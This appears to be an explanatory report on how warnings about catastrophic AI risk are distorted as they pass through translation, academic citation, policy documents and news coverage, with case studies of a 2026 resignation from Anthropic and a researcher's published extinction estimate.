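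In a reply to the post, a member of a Russian translation team reported that Google Translate had made fewer mistakes than 80 percent of the translators who sent in a test passage. The team also found that most readers failed to notice when a fluent translation said something different from the original. A translation that reads well therefore still needs checking, and a careful team can do this in four steps:

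1. Agree on a glossary before starting. Murphy lists alternatives, adds notes, dates each entry and marks some translations as tentative. In *Translations in Brazil*, the organiser of a Portuguese project counts its glossary, at about 20,000 words, among its major achievements.
2. Choose a translator who knows the subject and writes in their stronger language, as professionals do according to *Emerging trends translationese*.
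3. Have a second person compare the translation with the original. The Brazilian project hired separate revisers, and the organiser usually proofread the text after them.
4. Use back-translation for sentences that carry qualifiers. Someone who has not seen the original translates the new version back into English, and an editor compares the two.

Suppose a team had used Formosa Deportiva's sentence as a first draft of Coxon's claim. The claim has three qualifiers:

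| Qualifier | Original | Spanish draft | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who believes it | the people building AI | las personas que construyen la IA | the people who build AI |
| How likely it is | could | podría | could |
| By when | by the end of the decade | hacia el final de la década | towards the end of the decade |

The first two match, but the third does not. The editor asks the translator about it, and the translator changes the Spanish to *antes de que acabe la década*. This translates back as "before the decade ends", which has the right meaning despite the different wording.

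Back-translation misses errors when a misleading word still translates back to the original English. *Agente* will come back as "agent" even if Spanish readers imagined a police officer, and *seguridad* may come back as "safety" even if they were thinking of protection from hackers. To catch these errors, the team could ask a few native speakers to explain the sentence in their own words. A machine can do the back-translation cheaply, but it might supply the usual English phrase instead of what the Spanish means, which would hide a mistake.

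### The debate over whether to wait

A good method can't help if the English text is out of date, or if nobody yet knows how to explain the ideas in the new language. For such reasons, Todd argued in 2018 that effective altruists should delay most translations. He worried most about "lock in", where a poor first version can damage later efforts because websites and news articles stay around for years and first impressions are hard to change. His own organisation, 80,000 Hours, had this problem in English. Many people still thought it was mainly about earning money to give away, despite its repeated denials.

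He considered Chinese the hardest case. The first translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. He thought translating into French was relatively safe, and that translation into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest. In the meantime, he favoured talking to a few people with relevant expertise. Once a community had about 100 members, it could write its own materials and test them privately before publishing. He suggested imagining what the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, would have written if MacAskill were Chinese.

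Several people with experience outside the English-speaking world replied to Todd. One, citing the movement's work in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with him. This person said that introductory books had appeared in German but most advanced material had not, that the public still thought effective altruism was only about donating, and that journalists kept quoting the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide.

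An organiser of the Czech group disagreed. He thought his group's experience showed that translation could work and might not be worth delaying. He added that capable volunteers would lose interest or find other things to do while they waited, and that new groups might improve on the original ideas. Todd answered that the Czech founders already knew the English material well, so they had partly followed his advice.

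David Moss, another commenter, objected that most of the arguments were against mass media publicity, whereas a discussion group could use a translated text without broadcasting it. A Chinese reader living in the West broadly supported Todd, but thought a few professionally translated texts could be useful. The reader also warned that the Chinese government watches foreign movements that recruit people, so the personal approach carried risks too.

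In January 2022 Todd wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that he now favoured expansion more, ideally through well-funded teams of native speakers. Later that year Rose and Waldmann of Open Philanthropy invited people to apply for translation grants. They accepted the need for caution where politics made outreach risky, but saw no reason to keep waiting in languages such as French, Spanish or Japanese. Their priorities included courses on AI safety and governance. Open Philanthropy made around 40 grants, worth about $950,000. In November 2023 it stopped funding part-time translators because its staff had too little time to manage them, and sought full-time teams that would hire translators and check their work.

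One result is a Spanish site with more than 650,000 translated words. According to *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net*, the site's creators aimed to translate important new articles within a week of publication in English. They also planned sites in other languages, including Arabic and Japanese, which were among those Todd had advised waiting longest to translate into.

These projects don't show who was right about lock-in. A commenter proposed delaying the grants for some randomly chosen languages and comparing the results. Rose declined because the downsides of delay were too large and there were too few languages for a clear answer. The benefits of translating are also uncertain. The organiser of *Translations in Brazil* suspected that most of the people he wanted to reach could already read English, and that buying advertisements would usually attract more readers than posting new translations.

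Machine translation has weakened the case for waiting to translate these arguments until someone can do it well. Waiting made sense when it could keep bad first versions out of a language. Now a site such as Formosa Deportiva can publish a flawed translation without consulting anyone who knows the subject, so a careful team that waits may finish after that version is already out.

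## Citation in academic papers and policy documents

Citation distortion is a change in a claim's content, or in how well supported it seems, as documents cite one another. It can happen even when every reference is real. Arguments about catastrophic AI risk often pass through several layers of citation before an official reads them.

### What a citation tells the reader

An author may cite a paper to support a claim, to give useful background or because the author thinks the paper is wrong. The citation looks the same in each case. In an example from *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing*, one author calls a topic well studied and cites three papers as proof, while another calls it neglected and cites the same three as the only exceptions. Citation counts don't show this difference. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* acknowledges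 that a citation can express anything from credit to outright dismissal, but still uses citation totals to measure authority.

Readers often take any citation as support for a claim, because a reference looks like evidence and few people have time to look it up. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, that "those little numbers may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

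Authors sometimes cite a critique as if it supported the claim it criticises. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. Only 40 of the articles rejected the effect, while 468 treated it as real and 105 were neutral. In 404 cases the authors cited the critique as if it supported the effect, although many did so only by implication, for example by explaining how they had tried to avoid it. Letrud and Hernes suspect that many of these authors had not read or not understood the critique. They add that readers who are convinced by a critique may stop mentioning the effect, in which case the count misses them.

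The same could happen to critics of the AI arguments. The title of Thorstad's paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, does not indicate that he disputes the argument it names, so an author in a hurry could cite the paper in support of "AI systems may seek power".

### Greenberg's study of a medical claim

The best-known study of citation distortion concerns beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many papers claimed that it also builds up in, and damages, the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, wanted to know how this had come to be accepted, so he mapped everything published about it:

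1. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 766 papers in English that might discuss the claim.
2. He kept the 242 that did, and copied out each statement about it and the references given for that statement.
3. He recorded whether each paper contained original data on the claim, and whether each citation was supportive, neutral or critical.
4. He drew a network in which every paper was a point and every citation an arrow to the paper it cited, then used a computer to count the paths through it.

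A second researcher checked the text and citations from 17 percent of the papers. The network had 675 citations, which formed 220,553 paths supporting the claim.

Citation bias, one of three mechanisms Greenberg named, means systematically ignoring papers whose findings conflict with a claim. Four papers with original data supported the claim he studied, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. The four received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Two of the six also came from that laboratory, and its researchers never cited one of those two again, though they cited other original data on the subject 104 times.

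Amplification means that a belief spreads through papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the number of supportive paths, or chains of citations, grew 777-fold. Paths multiply faster because they branch. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 40 paths from the papers to the experiments. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent of the paths.

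Invention covers several ways in which a "fact" can appear without a finding behind it. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone. Nine of the 37 citations for the claim about timing led to papers that contained nothing about timing. In another case, researchers found neither the protein nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few muscle fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

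The distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine that relied on the claim, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention. He also ran a simulation in which every supportive paper acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network.

He did not test whether the claim was true, and one claim cannot show how common the problem is. Researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined 28 reviews that recommended fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease. All cited the one trial that supported the diets, and 23 cited none of the three that did not. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes much the same among surgeons who remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. But researchers may choose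 to map claims they already doubt, so these cases are better evidence of how distortion works than of how often it occurs.

### How often papers misstate their sources

Random checks of references give a better idea of how often papers misreport their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. A quotation here means any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it is word for word. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong.

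About half of the errors were major, which usually means the source does not support the claim at all. A typical minor error was citing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In another 5.3 percent of cases, the author cited a review for a finding that came from somewhere else. Error rates varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent.

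Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s. Their earlier paper, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), had put the error rate at 25.4 percent, but they have since changed how they count, so comparing the two headline figures would wrongly suggest that authors had become much more careful. Some studies report only how many references they checked, although authors often cite the same reference several times, so the new analysis estimates the number of quotations. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to the 28 older studies, the error rate was 17.0 percent, almost the same as now.

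A journal's prestige is a poor guide to its error rate, since impact factor explained less than a tenth of the variation. They advise authors to read the papers they cite instead of the abstracts, to cite original work instead of reviews, and to put each reference directly after the claim. They also want editors to spot-check quotations. They admit that similar advice has had little effect over the years.

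The usual way of grading citation errors works poorly for warnings about AI. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a paper on checking citations automatically, counts a claim that overstates its source or generalises too far as a minor error if the source supports part of it. That is reasonable for most medical details. But an author who turns "AI could cause a catastrophe" into "AI will cause a catastrophe" has changed the most important part of the claim. A study that found few major errors in papers on AI risk might therefore have counted the worst ones as minor.

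### Preprints, essays and company reports

Most of the medical studies checked articles in peer-reviewed journals. AI safety research often appears first as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) says that its survey of peer-reviewed work may miss important contributions for this reason. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) found many preprints in its search results, including some that peer-reviewed articles had cited extensively. Companies also publish test results on their own websites, and some of the most influential arguments began as essays or blog posts.

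Citation distortion may be more common in a field that relies on preprints, blog posts and company reports. Nobody independent has to approve a preprint, and its authors can revise it after others have cited it. Outsiders may be unable to check a company's data. One form of invention Greenberg identified was presenting brief conference abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers. Listing a blog post or company report in the same format as a journal article can similarly mislead readers.

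An essay can also supply premises that later papers build on without adding evidence for them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint, "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists", as resting on four premises, including that highly capable AI is likely this century. It calls Flint's case for taking the risk seriously compelling, then offers a code of research conduct "given the premises that drive urgency". This is a legitimate way to use an essay, and the code includes audits of uncertainty. But someone counting publications that support Flint's premises will now find two, with no more evidence than before.

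Preprints and blog posts are free to read, so anyone can check them with a click, while many medical papers are behind a paywall. Readers can point out a misquotation in the comments, and the author can fix it the same day. Peer review also seems to protect only weakly against misquotation, since about one in six quotations is wrong in journals that use it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety papers misstate their sources. The nearest studies check whether cited sources exist, so they would not catch a reference to a real paper that reached the opposite conclusion. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 1.08 percent of papers at AI conferences contained at least one invalid reference, about the same share as in the other fields it examined. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), an audit of more than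 2.4 million biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, and the share of affected papers had risen sharply since 2023. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps how the AI safety and ethics research communities connect, but it uses co-authorship because its researchers considered citations too noisy.

### One claim followed by hand

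Readers can follow a single claim from one document to the next without a network like Greenberg's. The claim that people could lose control of AI is a good example because official texts repeat it so often. Carlsmith gave an early detailed version in a 2021 report, with a probability of about 5 percent by 2070. Later writers did not necessarily take the claim from him.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which appeared in January of that year, included a definition of loss of control. In June, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that relied on the Report, restated it:

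| Version | Wording | What happened to the qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Nearly all of humanity loses its power for good | One man's estimate, with a probability and a date |
| Report, January 2025, definition | "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems escape "anyone's control" | The probability and date are gone, but the scenarios are explicitly hypothetical |
| Singapore Consensus, June 2025, definition | "scenarios where advanced AI systems" come to operate "outside of human control" | "Hypothetical future" is gone |
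| Singapore Consensus, later passage | A full quotation of the Report on how far experts disagree | The disagreement is back, with the period "within the next several years" |

Dropping "hypothetical future" changes little, because a scenario is by definition something that may not happen. It would matter more if someone quoted the definition alone in a speech. A second change is easier to overlook. The Report described "modest advancement" towards the abilities an AI system would need to undermine human control, whereas in the Singapore Consensus, evidence for those abilities "is growing". That may have been true, since researchers had published new tests in the intervening five months, but "growing" does not indicate how much. The Singapore Consensus immediately adds that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. If a later writer shortens this to "evidence of AI escaping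 control is growing", the claim will be about actual events rather than abilities.

The Report contains two versions of the disagreement. The passage quoted in the Singapore Consensus describes disagreement about the next several years and notes a broad consensus that current AI could not pose this risk. The box of key points at the head of the Report's section on loss of control gives the same range of opinion without specifying a time period. People who read only the box could take it to cover all future time.

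### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel. According to Bengio's page on the report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one panel member. The United States is not among the 29. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to use. Governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate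 reports line by line, but they had no such power over this report.

Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree about catastrophic risk. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, Arvind Narayanan, who compares AI with electricity, and Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the questions in AI Impacts' survey. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Their names do not show that they endorse the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including the Chair. "Hinton and Narayanan agree that AI poses serious risks" would therefore be a bad way to cite it.

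The rules on the UK Government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) require writers to say where and why experts disagree. Writers should work towards consensus but can record dissenting views. The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be severe.

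This wording is fair to each view but omits how many people hold it. A reader might assume that the three views have equal support, which would be false balance if very few people held one of them. AI Impacts' surveys don't show how support is divided, because respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, not of losing control within several years. Khlaaf's complaint about warnings without quantifiable evidence also applies here. The 2025 edition largely acknowledges this, calling the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

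In its summary, the 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The edition covers less than its predecessor. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly because a new United Nations panel was to assess such wider concerns. People who think talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does have an obvious reason to object to that choice. It would be wrong to cite the omission as a sign that experts have stopped worrying about bias.

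Readers may also doubt the Report's independence. Bengio, who is ultimately responsible for it, signed both the 2023 open letters. Part of its secretariat works in a British government institute, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The range of contributors is some reassurance, but an outsider would provide better evidence by checking a random sample of the Report's references against the text, as researchers have done for medical journals.

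Some accounts give the Report more authority than its writers claim. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from a policy news service, describes it as recommending several layers of protection, although the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It does discuss risk management practices at length, so the mistake is mainly in the word "recommend". AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, calls the Report "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts". More than 100 people contributed, but most were not its authors.

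### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments agreed on the wording of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed along with the European Union. Its strongest warning is of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, "stemming from the most significant capabilities of these AI models". It also says that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control".

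The Bletchley Declaration gives no probability or date. It also does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction less than six months earlier. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted the absence of these words and graded the wording "maybe B+".

The Bletchley Declaration limited its claim about the potential for catastrophe to the most significant capabilities of models at least as powerful as the best then available. A UK Government press release presented the claim as something the countries had agreed. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* then left out the limit, telling readers that frontier AI, "such generative AI chatbots and image generators", had this potential. Readers might wonder how an image generator could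 cause a catastrophe, and decide that the governments were being silly.

The wording of a negotiated text is evidence of what the governments that signed it were prepared to accept, but it is poor evidence of how large the risk is. Suppose one delegation would write "extinction", a second will go no further than "catastrophic harm", and a third prefers "serious harm" but would accept a brief mention of catastrophe. They might settle on "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They could reach the same compromise whether their scientific advisers put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or at 20 percent, so a reader cannot infer the advisers' estimate from the phrase.

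For the same reason, the absence of the word "extinction" does not show that governments had considered the possibility and rejected it. Some may have found it far-fetched, while others may have feared ridicule or wanted a term that also covered an attack with a biological weapon. The number of signatories adds little evidence either, because the governments probably relied on many of the same experts rather than carrying out 29 separate investigations.

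The Declaration is much better evidence about politics. It shows that in 2023 rival governments accepted "issues of control" as a proper subject for international cooperation and promised to support shared research on it, a promise campaigners can fairly hold them to.

Citing the Declaration and the International AI Safety Report together needs some care, because the summit led to the Report, and the 2026 edition refers to the Declaration to explain why it concentrates on the most advanced AI. Citing the two as independent proof that the danger is serious would be close to what Greenberg called amplification, since the Declaration contains no data. The Declaration does support a sentence such as "In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm," but a claim about how likely that harm is needs a different source.

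## How news organisations select and frame the warnings

Newsrooms must decide whether to cover a warning and how to word it, with much less time than the negotiators of the Bletchley Declaration, who could argue over single words. Both decisions shaped what the public heard in September 2026, when one resignation from the AI company Anthropic led to worldwide coverage of the risk of human extinction.

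### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

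In his most quoted sentence, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", he was reporting other people's opinion and gave no probability. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private, a claim outsiders cannot check. Much of the rest was about what to do. He was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" between American companies, thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities, and urged researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

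Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within hours. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him at length. He agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to. He then clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help.

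The number came from Hubinger and covered the period to 2036. Coxon gave a deadline of the end of 2030 at the latest, but no number. Hubinger attached no conditions to his number; his remark about present models only explains which systems he fears. Marcus Williams's estimate, by contrast, assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### Novelty and conflict

Journalists tend to choose stories that involve surprise, conflict, bad news or powerful people, among other features listed in *What is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2017). The argument that AI might escape human control is bad news, but it offers little surprise because it has changed little since 2014. When someone resigns over this risk, journalists have a new event, a person and a conflict to report.

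Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the claims were not new, since Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares had all made similar ones. A resignation is a good reason to run a story, but people unfamiliar with the argument could easily assume that researchers had just discovered something, when the news was mainly who was speaking and what he had given up.

A preference for novelty also affects coverage after the first story. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting, such as whether a product worked. Similarly, few reporters check a forecast's accuracy a year later, and those who returned to *AI 2027* did so when its authors changed their dates, which was itself news.

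In the same article, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic describes a "swarming effect" among journalists, who feel that the whole world is discussing something because people in their own social media feeds are. If he is right, the number of outlets covering a warning is a poor measure of how many editors independently judged it important.

Conflict makes a story easy to tell in a few sentences. On 15 September, David Muir opened ABC's evening news with President Trump rejecting the warnings while three rival AI companies agreed it was time to slow down. The disagreement was real and very important, but a viewer who hears only that executives see a danger and that the president calls it a hoax doesn't learn the reasons for either position.

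Before 2026, human extinction was far from the main AI risk in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which negative effects of AI the news media reported in 27 countries and sorted them into six categories. From most to least common, these were societal, legal and rights-related, content safety, cognitive, existential and environmental risks. The mix varied with the outlet's political leaning. That existential risks ranked fifth is some evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction had crowded out other harms, although a count of topics doesn't measure what audiences remember. The study also predates the coverage of Coxon's resignation.

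### How one estimate changed hands

Hubinger's estimate was short, public and easy to look up, so it makes a good test of how news organisations handle qualifiers. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* both made clear that the estimate was his own. Others attributed it to someone else or gave it a new deadline. These included a fact box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), O'Connell's essay *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column on whether to bother with a pension. Muir's version on ABC appears in *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a Fox News column that the Maryland radio station WFMD republished.

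| Version | Whose estimate | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | His own | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| CBS News | His own | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Financial Express | His own, explicitly not Anthropic's | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| The Korea Times, fact box | Anthropic's | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| ABC, quoted by WFMD | "a former AI researcher" | More than 10% | Within ten years |
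| O'Connell | Coxon's | About 10% | End of the decade |
| The Irish Times, pension column | A "whistleblower" at Anthropic | More than 10% | 2030 |

Anthropic had issued no official forecast, which would be bigger news than one employee's opinion. ABC's phrase "former AI researcher" fits Coxon, who had left the company, but not Hubinger, who still worked there. O'Connell attributed to Coxon a number that does not appear in his posts, then added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "publicly agreed with this assessment". Amodei had said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, which is not an endorsement of 10 percent.

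Moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 makes the claim far stronger. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would be about 4 percent over four. Hubinger did not say how he spreads the risk over the decade, so reporters shouldn't try to convert his figure. The phrases "by the end of the decade", "this decade" and "within the next decade" are easy to mix up, and the Los Angeles Times summary mentioned earlier also confused two of them. One Hindustan Times article, *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, made the opposite mistake. It said Coxon had claimed that AI could end humanity within the next decade, then quoted his actual words two paragraphs later. Writing "by 2030" or "by 2036" would prevent most of these errors.

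CBS News quoted Hubinger's first statement at length but left out his remark that present models pose a low risk, so a reader might have wondered whether the chatbot on their phone was dangerous. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), from the local news site SFist, kept the remark but dropped "more than" from the headline. The summary beneath the headline also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not stated. The addition makes his overall estimate apply only if people fail to take precautions, so a reader who expects precautions would conclude that he thinks the total risk is lower.

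Coverage also changed the verbs. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10 percent as a "prediction" that AI could kill everyone, though someone who gives an event those odds expects it not to happen. In its headline, companies are failing to act despite "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The article's summary states the estimate correctly.

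Careful quotation made one warning less clear. CBS News reported a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans", and the BBC wrote much the same, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. Hubinger, the researcher quoted, almost certainly meant the chance that it will do so. Most readers probably understood him anyway, but "a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans" would have been clearer and no more alarming than what he meant.

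News organisations did not always quote Coxon exactly. The headline of The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) changes his "gambling" to "playing". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* quotes him as calling the race "an arrogant gamble". He wrote "a hubristic gamble" in his post, though he may have used the simpler word in an interview. Neither change does much harm, but a reader who searches for the quotation may not find it.

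### Headlines, page titles and summaries

Headlines are often written by editors rather than reporters, sometimes after testing several versions on readers to see which gets the most clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed such tests from the website Upworthy, covering more than 105,000 headline variations. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. The effect is small, but an editor who always picks the version with the most clicks will drift towards gloomier headlines without intending to mislead.

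Even an accurate headline can mislead people who read the whole article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles under headlines that either fitted the main point or stressed something minor. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 percent in a year but fallen by 10 percent over a decade. Some participants saw a headline about the rise and others a headline about the fall. Misleading headlines made people remember factual articles less well and draw unsupported conclusions from opinion articles.

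In the September coverage, several of the worst mistakes were in text around the article, rather than in the article itself:

- KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced the ten-year period with "soon" in its headline, although the page's description gave the period correctly.
- At Fox Business, the headline on the article by McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, included the source, the number and the period. But the page title, which appears in browser tabs and often in search results, began "Senior Anthropic official admits". "Official" suggests that he was speaking for the company, and "admits" treats his opinion as a fact that someone had been hiding.
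- The Straits Times put an AI-generated summary above its article. It said that Anthropic "admits that it lacks a clear plan" to control superintelligent AI, when Hubinger had said so in a personal post.
- The Korea Times' fact box credited the estimate to Anthropic, but the article below it, by the news agency AFP, credited Hubinger and included his remark about present models.

An editor who checks only the article will miss all of these, and many people will read nothing else.

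The Associated Press used a more restrained headline, which appears on MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It contains nothing false or exaggerated, but it does not indicate that the danger Coxon had in mind was the death of everyone. This wording also had a drawback, because someone who saw only the headline might have pictured biased hiring software.

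### Company announcements and press releases

Felix Simon, who studies news and AI at Oxford, told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) supports him on where the stories come from. It examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed since.

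Exaggeration in the news can begin in the announcements that journalists depend on. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 related news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it was stronger than the corresponding statement in the original paper.

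| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause, from research that showed only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people, from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added their own exaggerations, as the last column shows, but far less often than they repeated those in the release. The researchers only observed what happened, so they could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. They also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, which suggests a press officer can be careful without losing much publicity.

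The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release, with its misleading comparison to nuclear war, fits the pattern.

Sumner and colleagues could compare every press release with a published paper. Reporters who cover AI companies may not be able to do the same, because when a company describes a test of its own model in a blog post, the post may be both the announcement and the only evidence. The sensible response is to tell readers that the company tested its own product and that nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

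### False balance

The classic example of false balance is news coverage of climate change. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles from four leading American newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first view.

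Quoting an expert from each side can obscure a consensus even when the audience is told how many experts hold each view. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. These participants were worse than the others at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided.

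Balance is harder to define for catastrophic AI risk because researchers' estimates vary widely. A television debate between someone certain of doom and someone who calls the risk a hoax gives each side equal time but leaves out most researchers. A producer could get closer to balance by inviting someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent and is uncomfortable with that.

Some critics had the opposite complaint about September's coverage, that sceptics hardly appeared in it. The Prospect essay says that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger asked remarkably little about where the pair's claims came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with critical voices ignored or confined to a "sceptics box". On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, the presenter replied "Wow.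 Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

That interview may also explain why the NDTV article discussed earlier credited Hinton with a 10 percent estimate. If he was only agreeing that Hubinger's figure was reasonable, NDTV reported one estimate as if it were two.

People who build AI systems have relevant knowledge, such as how fast the systems are improving and how poorly anyone understands them, but that doesn't make them good at estimating the chance of extinction. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the two companies, thinks that working there can make people worse at it. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he describes a "religious energy" among the companies' staff that distorts their view of technical progress. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but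 takes biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. A reporter who wanted a sceptic could have quoted him without implying that AI must be either catastrophic or harmless.

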